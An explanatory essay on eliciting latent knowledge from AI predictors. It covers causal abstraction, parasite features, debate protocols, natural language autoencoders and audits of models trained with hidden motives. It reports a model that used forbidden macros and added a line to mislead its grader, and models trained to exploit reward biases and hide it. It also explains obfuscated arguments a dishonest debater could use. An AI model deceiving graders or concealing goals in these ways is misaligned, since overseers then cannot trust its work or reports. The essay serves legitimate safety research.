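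When a model reasoned by itself, β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the debating forum, where there is no correct answer. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. Models with a larger β₁ also made less accurate forecasts, which suggests their growing confidence wasn't justified.

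The models date from 2025 or earlier, and He and colleagues didn't systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, as today's leading models are. In their data, DeepSeek R1, which had such training, strengthened its earlier beliefs less than DeepSeek V3 on all three kinds of question, both with no special prompt and when told to think critically. But R1 still showed the effect, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell how much the effect would shrink with better training.

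Written reasoning also changes where a reporter could find a model's conclusions. ARC worried about a predictor that does part of its thinking on scratch paper, and the leading models now work in much that way. Before such a model has reasoned about a plan, its activations may contain no conclusion about tampering for a probe to find. Afterwards, the conclusion may be in the text, where the owners can read it. But He and colleagues measured only the beliefs the models expressed, and a model that writes "the chance of tampering is 1%" may encode a different figure in its activations.

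## Can a network's reasoning be rewritten as an explicit model?

A model's written reasoning may not match its activations, so the SmartVault's owners would be better off with an explicit model that reasons as the predictor does and that people can inspect step by step. This could be a Bayes net or a short program. Distillation here means reproducing a network's reasoning as such a model.

To be faithful, the new form has to:

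- give the same outputs as the network;
- go through intermediate steps that correspond to states inside the network;
- predict correctly how the network's output changes when someone alters one of those states.

Matching a network's outputs is weak evidence that an explicit model captures its reasoning, since a network can add 47 and 38 correctly without carrying a digit. It is better evidence if the model's intermediate steps also match the network's internal states. But the network may not use all the information in those states, so one also has to alter them and see how the output changes.

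### Moving a state from one run to another

The theory of causal abstraction makes these conditions exact. It treats the network and the explicit model as causal graphs. The explicit model is a correct description if changing one of its steps always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9.

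Suppose the network first computes a + b, keeps the result at a certain location, and then adds c. To test this:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), where it outputs 15, and record the state at the location.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the state at the location with the recorded one.

If the location holds a + b, it now holds 9 instead of 3. The network still has 3 for c, so it should output 12, which is wrong for both inputs.

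One successful swap isn't enough. Each number in the second input is three larger than in the first, so the network would also output 12 if the location held b + c or a + c. Using (3, 5, 9) as the second input separates these possibilities:

| What the location holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (3, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a only | 9 | 8 |
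| b only | 9 | 9 |
| c only | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 11 |
| a + c | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 17 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the right output for every pair of inputs. With 1,000 possible inputs, that makes a million ordered pairs.

A failed swap shows that this location doesn't have the role of a + b in the network's computation. The network may still compute a + b somewhere else, spread it over several locations, or keep a second copy that the swap doesn't change. Only repeated failure across many candidate locations is evidence that the network doesn't use the algorithm, and a large network has too many locations to test them all.

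The same test could work on the vault's predictor. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general account of the theory, leaves out probability because neural networks compute deterministically, but one can treat the probabilities themselves as the steps. The paper also explains how to score an imperfect match by the share of swaps that give the expected output. In the earlier example, the predictor puts tampering at 49% for a plan with feature X and at 1% for an ordinary plan. Moving the supposed tampering state from the feature X run into the ordinary run should raise the forecast that the diamond will look safe from about 2% to about 50%. If the forecast stays at 2%, that state doesn't drive it, even if a probe can read the probability of tampering from that state.

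### A partial match in a language model

Real networks rarely pass every swap. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to classify how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program had labelled each pair by working up a tree, comparing first words, then phrases, then whole sentences. BERT got 88% of new examples right, and an LSTM got 46%.

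To test whether BERT had learned something like the tree, they took 1,000 examples it answered correctly and swapped states between every pair. For each step of the tree, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the expected answer. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every step, but the LSTM's groups were much smaller.

Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every tested location in BERT, but swaps worked at only a few.

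This is good evidence that BERT had learned parts of the tree, but it doesn't show that BERT can be rewritten as the tree. The match holds only within the groups. The researchers also tested one step at a time, so BERT may not carry out the whole tree on any given example. An owner who used such a match to check the vault's plans would need to know whether the next plan belonged to a group where the match holds.

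### Variables that no neuron holds

Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, and each neuron may help store several variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't find these checks in any set of neurons, but they found them after rotating the space of activations. If the activations of two neurons are the east and north axes of a map, the variable may lie along the north-east diagonal.

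The general method is to choose an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activations h into a new set of coordinates. The swap then takes place in the new coordinates:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁), with one part taken from φ(h₂))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs. Researchers usually find φ by gradient descent, training it so that as many swaps as possible give the result the algorithm predicts.

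However, the search now optimises the same thing that the test measures. If φ is flexible enough, it might create the pattern instead of finding it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even when two models agree under all corresponding changes, their agreement doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

### With a free choice of mapping, almost everything matches

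Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any network matches any algorithm under these assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
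- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because φ can carry out the algorithm itself. A layer's activations identify the input, so φ can decode all three numbers, add a and b, and put the sum in the part that the researchers swap. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that make the network output 12. The network itself may instead have added b and c first, or memorised a table of answers.

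The experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in a small network's third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where in the network the computation happened. With a flexible φ, the difference between layers disappeared. The flexible maps also matched more than 80% of swaps in a network with random weights.

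Another test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The match was perfect in models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

The matches had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in φ's training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect φ exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

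The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem. They argued that simple theories of what it means to carry out a computation are trivial, because under a loose enough mapping an ordinary object would carry out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the new theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind, because it applies even when the mapping has to respect cause and effect.

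Christiano and colleagues warned of the same thing in 2021. They say a fact is fairly easy to read from a network if a single neuron represents it. In the hard cases, a familiar concept such as "diamond" is a very complicated function of the network's activations, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter can then "make up" the structure people are looking for. People would have to choose between many interpretations, and a complete rule for choosing would be a plausible solution to ELK.

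### Why true statements can come cheap

The problem also affects a reporter that translates honestly. In logic, an interpretation maps each word to something in a chosen domain, and a sentence is true under an interpretation if it holds of those things. Suppose the domain is the predictor's network, and training rewards any interpretation under which people's answers come out true. Such an interpretation need not map "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds.

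Even one word can be interpreted in many ways that fit everything people have said. Suppose people have labelled 200 videos "the diamond is safe" or "the diamond is gone". Functions of the activations that give the right label for all 200 can still give any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers on ten other, unlabelled videos.

Logicians can also construct an interpretation that makes any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that such an interpretation exists, and the proof shows how to build one from the symbols themselves. A reporter could similarly work out what people would say and then construct a dictionary that makes those statements true. Its answers would never contradict the predictor under that dictionary, but they would be the same as a human simulator's.

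This kind of truth is easy to achieve because feedback comes from only one side. When someone translates between two human languages, speakers of both can object to a bad translation. Here, the vault's owners can correct the reporter if it misuses "diamond", but the reporter gets no correction from the predictor when it misreads the predictor's activations.

Researchers could prefer simple dictionaries, as scientists prefer simple theories, which would exclude many of the strange ones. But if the right dictionary is very complicated, as in the Game of Life, this preference could lead them to the wrong one. They could also follow the network through training and note when a representation first appears and what it responds to. This would give them evidence from before the network became hard to understand, though they might lose track if it later reorganised its concepts.

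### Restricting the mapping, and what it costs

The strictest rule allows only swaps of whole neurons. This makes it hard to read structure into a network that isn't there, but researchers following the rule would have missed the checks in the network that compares pairs. Most researchers instead allow rotations or other linear maps, because they assume that networks store concepts as directions in activation space.

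Linear maps have generally worked well. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, they matched the algorithm more closely as the language model got better at the task, while flexible maps matched it throughout training. But the linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

Linear maps miss anything that a network stores in another way. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that use magnitude to store the order of symbols, with several symbols layered along the same directions. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable non-linearly and using it. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is growing, and cite work on how language models do arithmetic.

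Linear maps can also produce variables that aren't in the network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Moving the "no carry" state from the second sum into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations alone couldn't make these swaps work, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. The following toy version shows how such a map can succeed without finding the network's real method. Let c be +1 if there is a carry and −1 if there isn't, and suppose that later layers ignore c. Let s be another direction, normally 0, that lowers the answer by 10 when negative and raises it by 10 when positive. Now use the coordinates

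z₁ = c, z₂ = s − c

For 27 + 64, c is 1 and s is 0, so z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. For 18 + 11, z₁ = −1. Substituting this z₁ into the first sum and converting back gives c = −1 and s = z₂ + z₁ = −2. Because s is negative, the answer falls to 81, as the carrying algorithm predicts. This happens even though the network never used c to do the sum, because the map connects a direction that only records the carry to one that happens to change the answer.

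Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, and their plots of Llama's activations show this arrangement. When they removed the two dimensions that the map used, Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use those dimensions, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

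They also made another language model behave as if the gender of a sentence's subject decided whether the verb was plural, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows such a rule. For real subject-verb agreement, the direction that records the subject's number and the direction that changes the verb were aligned, so plotting the two is a useful check.

In the vault example, a parasite feature could connect a direction that records feature X to another direction that changes the predicted video. The swaps would then seem to confirm a variable for tampering, but a reporter that read this variable would report whether the plan had feature X, regardless of what the predictor had inferred about the camera.

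One could restrict linear maps further by requiring that they never make a vector longer, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does when it defines a network's representations. This would make parasites rarer, because connecting two directions often means amplifying a small difference. Parasites could still occur, though. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, they can occur even with rotations, which never change a vector's length.

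Another approach is to judge a mapping by what it predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that even a bizarre mapping shows a network carrying out an algorithm, because the mapping gives perfect control over the output. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict the network's behavior in new situations. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

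There is some evidence that real variables pass this test. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in language models, which helped them predict whether a model would still get a task right when it was varied, for example by giving a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Prediction is a weaker guide in the cases that matter most for ELK, because the owners can check whether a mapping works on new plans that they understand, but not on a plan that fools them.

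In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about comparing the *reasons* an interpretation is consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will very probably still be there after eleven, and a good reporter's answers should fit that expectation. A direct translator's answers may fit simply because one neuron represents the diamond at ten minutes, another represents it at eleven, and a large weight connects them. A human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story people would find consistent.

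Training could then favour reporters whose consistency has a short explanation, or an explanation that lies in the predictor rather than the reporter. This would directly penalise made-up structure. But Christiano and colleagues could not say exactly what counts as an explanation or how to compare two explanations, and they called the idea vague.

### How much of a real network people can rewrite

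Researchers have had most success with narrow tasks. In GPT-2 small, they have traced the circuit, a small set of connected parts, that handles sentences about who gave what to whom. Prakash and colleagues found the lookbacks in a model with 70 billion parameters, but they used very simple stories. In some small networks, algorithmic structure gradually replaces memorised answers, and the network starts to handle new cases at about the same time. These networks are good candidates for rewriting because they contain a compact method.

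Arithmetic shows how hard it is to go further. Researchers have described language models as adding with a collection of rules of thumb, with trigonometry, or perhaps with a carried digit, though what looked like a carried digit in Llama turned out to reflect something else. These descriptions may suit different models or different parts of one model. But when it is this hard to establish how a network adds two numbers, a complete account of how it predicts a burglary is a long way off.

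Rewriting a network's reasoning can also fail because the network has no compact method that people would recognise. This may be why Vafa and colleagues' formula search found only nonsensical laws of gravity.

The owners may not need to rewrite the whole network as an explicit model. A verified account of how the predictor determines whether the camera is working would be valuable even if they couldn't explain the rest. But they would still have to show that no other part of the network also affects the forecast of what the camera will show.

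### Copying the answers instead

Building a new model that imitates a network's answers is much easier. For example, one could fill in the tables of a Bayes net by asking a language model for each probability. With yes-or-no variables, the four-node net for the vault needs eight numbers: one for X, one for a successful defence, two for tampering (with and without X), and four for whether the diamond looks safe. But a variable with k parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, so a variable with 20 parents would require more than a million questions.

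People can inspect such a net, but it records the language model's answers, not how the model produces them. If the model gives the answer a person would, a 1% probability of tampering given X, the net will contain the same mistake. The answers may also contradict each other, as in the coherence tests. Richens and colleagues' method of recovering a world model from an agent's choices has a similar limit, because it doesn't show how the agent makes those choices.

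Comparing the net's forecasts with the predictor's would reveal a crude copy. Given X, a net with the person's figures would assign a 2% chance to the diamond looking safe, while the predictor assigns 50%.

A net built from a human simulator's answers would be harder to detect. In the earlier example, the simulator assigned a probability of 25% each to tampering and defence, and 0.25% to both together. A net with an arrow between tampering and defence can match all three figures. In that net, the diamond looks safe in 25% + 25% − 0.25%, or about 50%, of cases, which matches the predictor. But the net attributes half of these cases to a successful defence, and the predictor gives a successful defence only a 1% chance.

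Swapping internal states could show the difference between the net and the predictor. Suppose someone finds where the predictor represents the chance of a successful defence, and replaces that state with the one from an ordinary plan, where the chance is 1%. According to the net, the forecast should fall well below 50%. The predictor's forecast would barely change, because the original state already represented a 1% chance.

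An explicit model that only imitates a network's answers can still help predict those answers in familiar cases, which may be all that someone needs. It can't be trusted to reveal the network's latent knowledge, because the answers may not include that knowledge.

### Building in the structure from the start

Developers can also train a network to have a particular structure, instead of looking for structure after training. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), they choose an explicit model and then train the network so that swapping a state has the effect that the explicit model predicts. In the addition example, they would decide in advance which part of the network should hold a + b, and correct the network whenever a swap that should give 12 gave something else.

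This requires the developers to know a suitable explicit model beforehand. The vault's owners want a powerful predictor partly because it may discover ways to tamper that nobody has thought of, and they can't specify the steps for reasoning about those.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a more ambitious plan, which he calls Scientist AI. The system would try to understand the world but, like the laws of physics, have no preference about what happens. In a talk about the plan, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes how the system's variables would get their meaning.

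In an ordinary model with hidden variables, people can give examples only of the variables they observe. Nothing then tells them what a hidden variable means, and this is how Bengio describes the ELK problem. In Scientist AI, every variable is a statement in ordinary language, such as "the vault has corrupted the camera feed". A neural network Q estimates the probability of any statement Y in a context X:

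Q(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | X, training data)

The target on the right is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give Y after seeing all the data. Anything that people can express in words can be a variable, so there is no fixed list. Bengio expects the network to handle statements it has never seen because language models already generalise this way.

To teach the network the difference between truth and what people say, developers would rewrite the training data. They would enter a proven theorem as "X is true", but a social media post or a claim in a scientific paper as "someone wrote X", which is true even if X is false. The network can then consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for why someone wrote X, among others such as a wish to deceive. At run time, people would ask the network whether X is true, not what someone would write about it.

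Bengio doesn't claim that this solves ELK. He imagines the system answering "true", "false" or "unknown" and argues that with enough data and computation, its confident answers will be correct, and that at worst it will answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. For an uncertain event, people would ask about the probability instead, for example whether the chance of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95. The owners would approve a plan only if the system was confident that the chance of harm was low enough.

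If this worked, a system that failed to report tampering could make the owners miss out on a good plan, but not lose the diamond. They might miss out on many good plans, though, if the system answered "unknown" about most plans too complicated for people to check.

The greatest difficulty is that the network may not learn the intended meaning of "is true". People decide which statements get that label, so even if they make no mistakes, the network could learn that "X is true" means "careful people would be sure of X". This is the ambiguity in the theorems of Friedl and colleagues, and putting the variables into words doesn't remove it. Bengio's guarantee applies in the limit of infinite data and computation, and it isn't clear how much protection it gives with finite amounts.

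An audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan was most likely to be difficult. He said he couldn't completely rule out that the variables' meanings would drift, and suggested testing whether they still match an ordinary language model's interpretation. This test would catch a system that started using "diamond" to mean something else. It would help less with tampering that the ordinary model doesn't interpret correctly either.

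Another questioner worried that attackers could plant false statements in the training data. Bengio replied that the data would record where each statement came from and that developers would label as true only what they were sure of. Relatively few statements would then be labelled as true, which is partly why he wants the network to infer the truth of the others as explanations. Developers would also have to protect the process that collects and labels the data.

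The target posterior also depends on a prior, and Bengio assumes a fairly uninformative one. The predictor and the person in the vault example both follow Bayes' rule, but they disagree about tampering because they start from different beliefs about what repeated memory access can do. Scientist AI would have to learn from its data what such access can do, and nobody could check the exact posterior on a problem of realistic size.

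Bengio also argues that such a predictor is unlikely to develop goals of its own. In the board game Go, he says, perhaps one move in 100 is good enough, so random moves would win a game of 100 moves with a probability of about 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Predictors that skilfully bias their answers to achieve something should be similarly rare among all possible predictors. But training doesn't choose predictors at random, so their rarity is reassuring only if nothing in the training favours predictors with such a bias. Bengio therefore also wants to rule out rewarding a system for reducing its future errors, which it could do by influencing people.

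Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. In the talk, he presented a design and arguments for it, some of which he was still writing up, but no results from a working system.

People could read only some of the reasoning of even a working Scientist AI. Its statements and explanations would be in plain language, but a neural network would still calculate the probabilities. If the system explained a safe-looking video by saying that the vault had defended the diamond, people could read that explanation without knowing whether the explanation had produced the forecast. They could test this with another swap, replacing the statement with "the vault has corrupted the camera feed" and checking whether the system's other predictions change as they should.

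## Can AI assistants recover what another model knows?

A powerful predictor may be too complicated for people to understand on their own, but other AIs could help. Assistants could teach the vault's owners what the predictor has learned, so that the owners can label more cases correctly. Assistants could also describe the predictor's activations in words. ARC studied the teaching approach in theory in 2021, and researchers have since built and tested tools that read activations.

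### Teaching people what the predictor knows

The human simulator does well in training because the labels contain only what a person could tell from the video and the actions. ARC's first attempt at better labels is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then say what really happened. A reporter that imitates the observer gets these cases wrong. But the observer would understand the operator's tricks after a short explanation, so a reporter can match the operator's labels by imitating an extremely thorough person who checks for every trick people could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that depends on physics nobody has discovered.

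The next proposal is to teach the operators more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to understand the world better, from reading books to running experiments, and they imagine AI assistants doing it much faster. If the assistants discover that repeated access to one location in memory can corrupt the camera feed, and explain why, the operators can stage this kind of tampering and label it correctly. A reporter that repeats the operators' old beliefs will then mislabel those examples.

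ARC's counterexample is that assistants may need far more computation than gradient descent. Gradient descent keeps whatever changes to a network improve its predictions, whether or not anyone could explain them, while assistants have to find knowledge in a form that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a more powerful AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The model that explains could easily take far more computation to train.

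ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor without precautions, since developers might not use one that needs much more. Suppose, hypothetically, that the predictor costs $1 billion to train, its owners can spend another $100 million on honesty, and explaining everything the predictor knows would cost $20 billion. The assistants will then explain only part of what it knows. A reporter can fit every label by giving the answers that a person who had learned only that part would believe, and it will be wrong about whatever the assistants left out.

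Nobody has measured the resources each route would need for a whole predictor, and ARC says only that either route could need fewer for a given kind of knowledge. One sentence in a textbook can sometimes replace many examples. The owners also don't need to learn everything the predictor knows, only enough to recognise tampering. But the vault searches for plans that look good to them, so it may find a kind of tampering they haven't learned to recognise.

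### Adopting the best model directly

If gradient descent finds knowledge more cheaply than science does, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which works roughly like this:

1. Consider many possible changes z to a person's picture of the world.
2. Train a model to predict what a person, with help from assistants, would forecast after adopting z.
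3. Search for the z that leads to the best forecasts.

If vᵢ is the video that followed the actions aᵢ, and P_H is the person's forecast, one can write the search as maximising

∑ log P_H(vᵢ | aᵢ, z)

Real people could not study billions of candidates, so step 2 needs an accurate human model, this time for an honest purpose. If everything goes well, the search finds the best z possible with the computation used for the predictor. A person who has adopted this z then operates the vault and labels the results.

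ARC hopes that z would add to what people know, perhaps about transistors, without changing the concepts "diamond" and "robber". But the search selects z only for how well it forecasts, and the z that forecasts best may not use either concept. A person using that z could predict every pixel of the video without knowing whether there is a diamond in the room, as if running a computer program by hand. This strategy would then fail too, because of ontology mismatch.

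The owners would at least have access to the model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it, along with a computer to run it on and a program that turns the results into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the code themselves, but once they had it, they might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to chairs and people, because the right correspondence would "click into place".

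ARC doesn't expect anyone to have those years. It hopes to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any Bayes net, because such a description might provide a training objective for the reporter, but it doesn't have one yet. Feeling that a correspondence is right isn't enough, since a flexible enough mapping can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm, and a human simulator's answers fit together because they are the ones people would find convincing. The feeling would be better evidence if the mapping were simple and also explained parts of the network that nobody had used to find it.

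### Whether people can trust the assistants

All of this assumes the assistants are honest. Christiano and colleagues assume this deliberately, because Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if existing proposals for trustworthy assistants succeeded.

One such proposal is amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to AI helpers, and combining their answers. Developers train a new AI to give the combined answer directly, use it as the next helper, and repeat. Proponents hope people can check the answers to the smallest questions, so that every larger answer builds on answers they have checked.

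In debate, two AIs argue about an answer and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent says one function returns the wrong value. The two AIs trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use, and the judge can look that up without understanding the program.

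The original theory of debate assumed that both AIs had unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument. Suppose it claims that a number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. If the number is 8,051, an honest opponent can point to the range containing 83, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. If the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The opponent knows that one of the ranges contains a factor but can't say which, so it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's 2020 experiments.

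A dishonest assistant could defend a plan for the vault in the same way, by splitting a million actions into groups and saying that no group tampers with the camera.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is to stop asking the opponent to find the flaw. In their protocol:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
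4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose there are ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

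0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The obfuscation earns nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can always do about this well, whatever the prover tries. (Their first preprint had an error in the main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.)

An honest prover is sure to win only if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, "most studies find that it works" is stable with ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its q subclaims is false, such as "nothing in this plan tampers with the camera", has ρ = q, the highest and therefore worst value possible.

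The bound on the estimator's work also rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each step. It contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover shrinks with each layer of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five layers, it is 1/4,096, which would be hard to detect in noisy training.

When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones. The owners might then turn down many good plans, but a false argument would still not win.

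Debate can reveal only what the debaters know. If the predictor has discovered a new way to corrupt the camera and neither debater has, they will honestly agree that the plan looks fine. One could build a debater from the predictor, but something would still have to put the predictor's knowledge into words, which is the reporter's job.

### Tools that put activations into words

Sparse autoencoders, the oldest of these tools, rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a long fixed list. A language model looks at the texts in which each feature is strongest and writes a short label for it. A feature that is strong whenever a text describes a camera failing might get the label "camera malfunction". The labels are convenient, but they cover only the concepts on the list.

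Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt, so that users can ask it any question about them. They trained this oracle on about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions the other model had received, whether a review was positive, or which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations. The oracle is therefore a reporter in ARC's sense, and its developers hope it will generalise from questions they can check to questions they can't.

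Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without the labelled questions for most of their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model that they want to study. One copy, V, turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text. The other, R, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

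‖h − R(V(h))‖²

and the finished NLAs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic uses NLAs to test new models before release. In one case, its model Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA described this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, though the model had written nothing about misleading anyone.

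The NLA is attractive for eliciting latent knowledge because its main training doesn't use human descriptions of activations, so it isn't rewarded for repeating people's mistakes. But it isn't rewarded for truth either. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the objective scores claims equally if they lead to the same reconstruction. In principle, V could write "the diamond is safe" whenever the predictor represents it as gone, and R could learn to interpret that sentence as meaning the diamond is gone.

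Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make such codes less likely by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and penalising V for drifting too far from normal language. When they paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the NLAs apparently weren't relying on a secret code. The explanations still contain many plain errors. For example, an explanation of a text about a rabbit and a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which never appeared in the text.

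### Tests on models with something to hide

To find out whether these tools work, researchers train a model to have a secret and see whether the tool can discover it.

Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it, and others that follow a coded instruction without revealing it. They gave the oracle these models' activations and asked it directly for the secret word or instruction.

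Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder task. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that the models that score AIs in training are biased toward such habits. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

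In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to confess to it. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model using one tool at a time.

| What the model hid | Tool | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word (Karvonen and colleagues) | Activation oracle | 21% | 4% with the best earlier interpretability tool |
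| A coded instruction (Karvonen and colleagues) | Activation oracle | 59% | 52% with the best earlier interpretability tool |
| A motive (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | NLA, without the training data | 12–15% | Under 3% with other tools |
| One of 14 behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Having the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% | 35.5% with conversation alone |

The rates for the hidden motive come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers.

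The most successful tool in the table works without access to the model's internals. Tools that use the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the AuditBench models that were easiest to audit, but on harder ones they made little difference or lowered it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors often failed to use a tool that had produced good evidence, or couldn't separate that evidence from noise.

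That gives the vault's owners little reassurance. Enough varied conversation can expose a model that flatters people, because it will sooner or later flatter the auditor. But a predictor that knows about tampering may never show it in its output, because the video looks the same with or without tampering.

Every model in these tests had a secret, so the success rates don't measure how often a tool would report a secret in a model that has none. AuditBench gives the auditor ten guesses and counts any correct one as a success, so nine wrong guesses don't lower the score.

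Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do give a rough false-alarm rate for a different use, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. According to Anthropic, it also flagged 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark. The rate fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, as one would expect. But nobody knows how often the model was actually suspicious, so the 26% can't be compared with a true figure.

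### Reading or guessing?

A tool can describe a model's knowledge correctly without having read it from the model's activations. If the activations show that the text is about a burglary, a language model can fill in the rest from what it already knows about burglaries. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) checks for this by giving a model the original text and no activations. On some of the standard tasks, that model did as well as the tools that use activations.

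The secret-word test passes this check because the word appears nowhere in the prompt and the oracle was not trained on activations from the secret-keeping models. Its 21% accuracy must therefore come largely from reading the activations.

The hidden motive is harder to judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the target model, so its starting weights already contained what the target had learned about the invented study. When an explanation named the study, that information may have come from the activation or from V's own weights. An auditor can use the clue in either case, but if it came from V's weights, it isn't evidence of what the target was processing at that moment.

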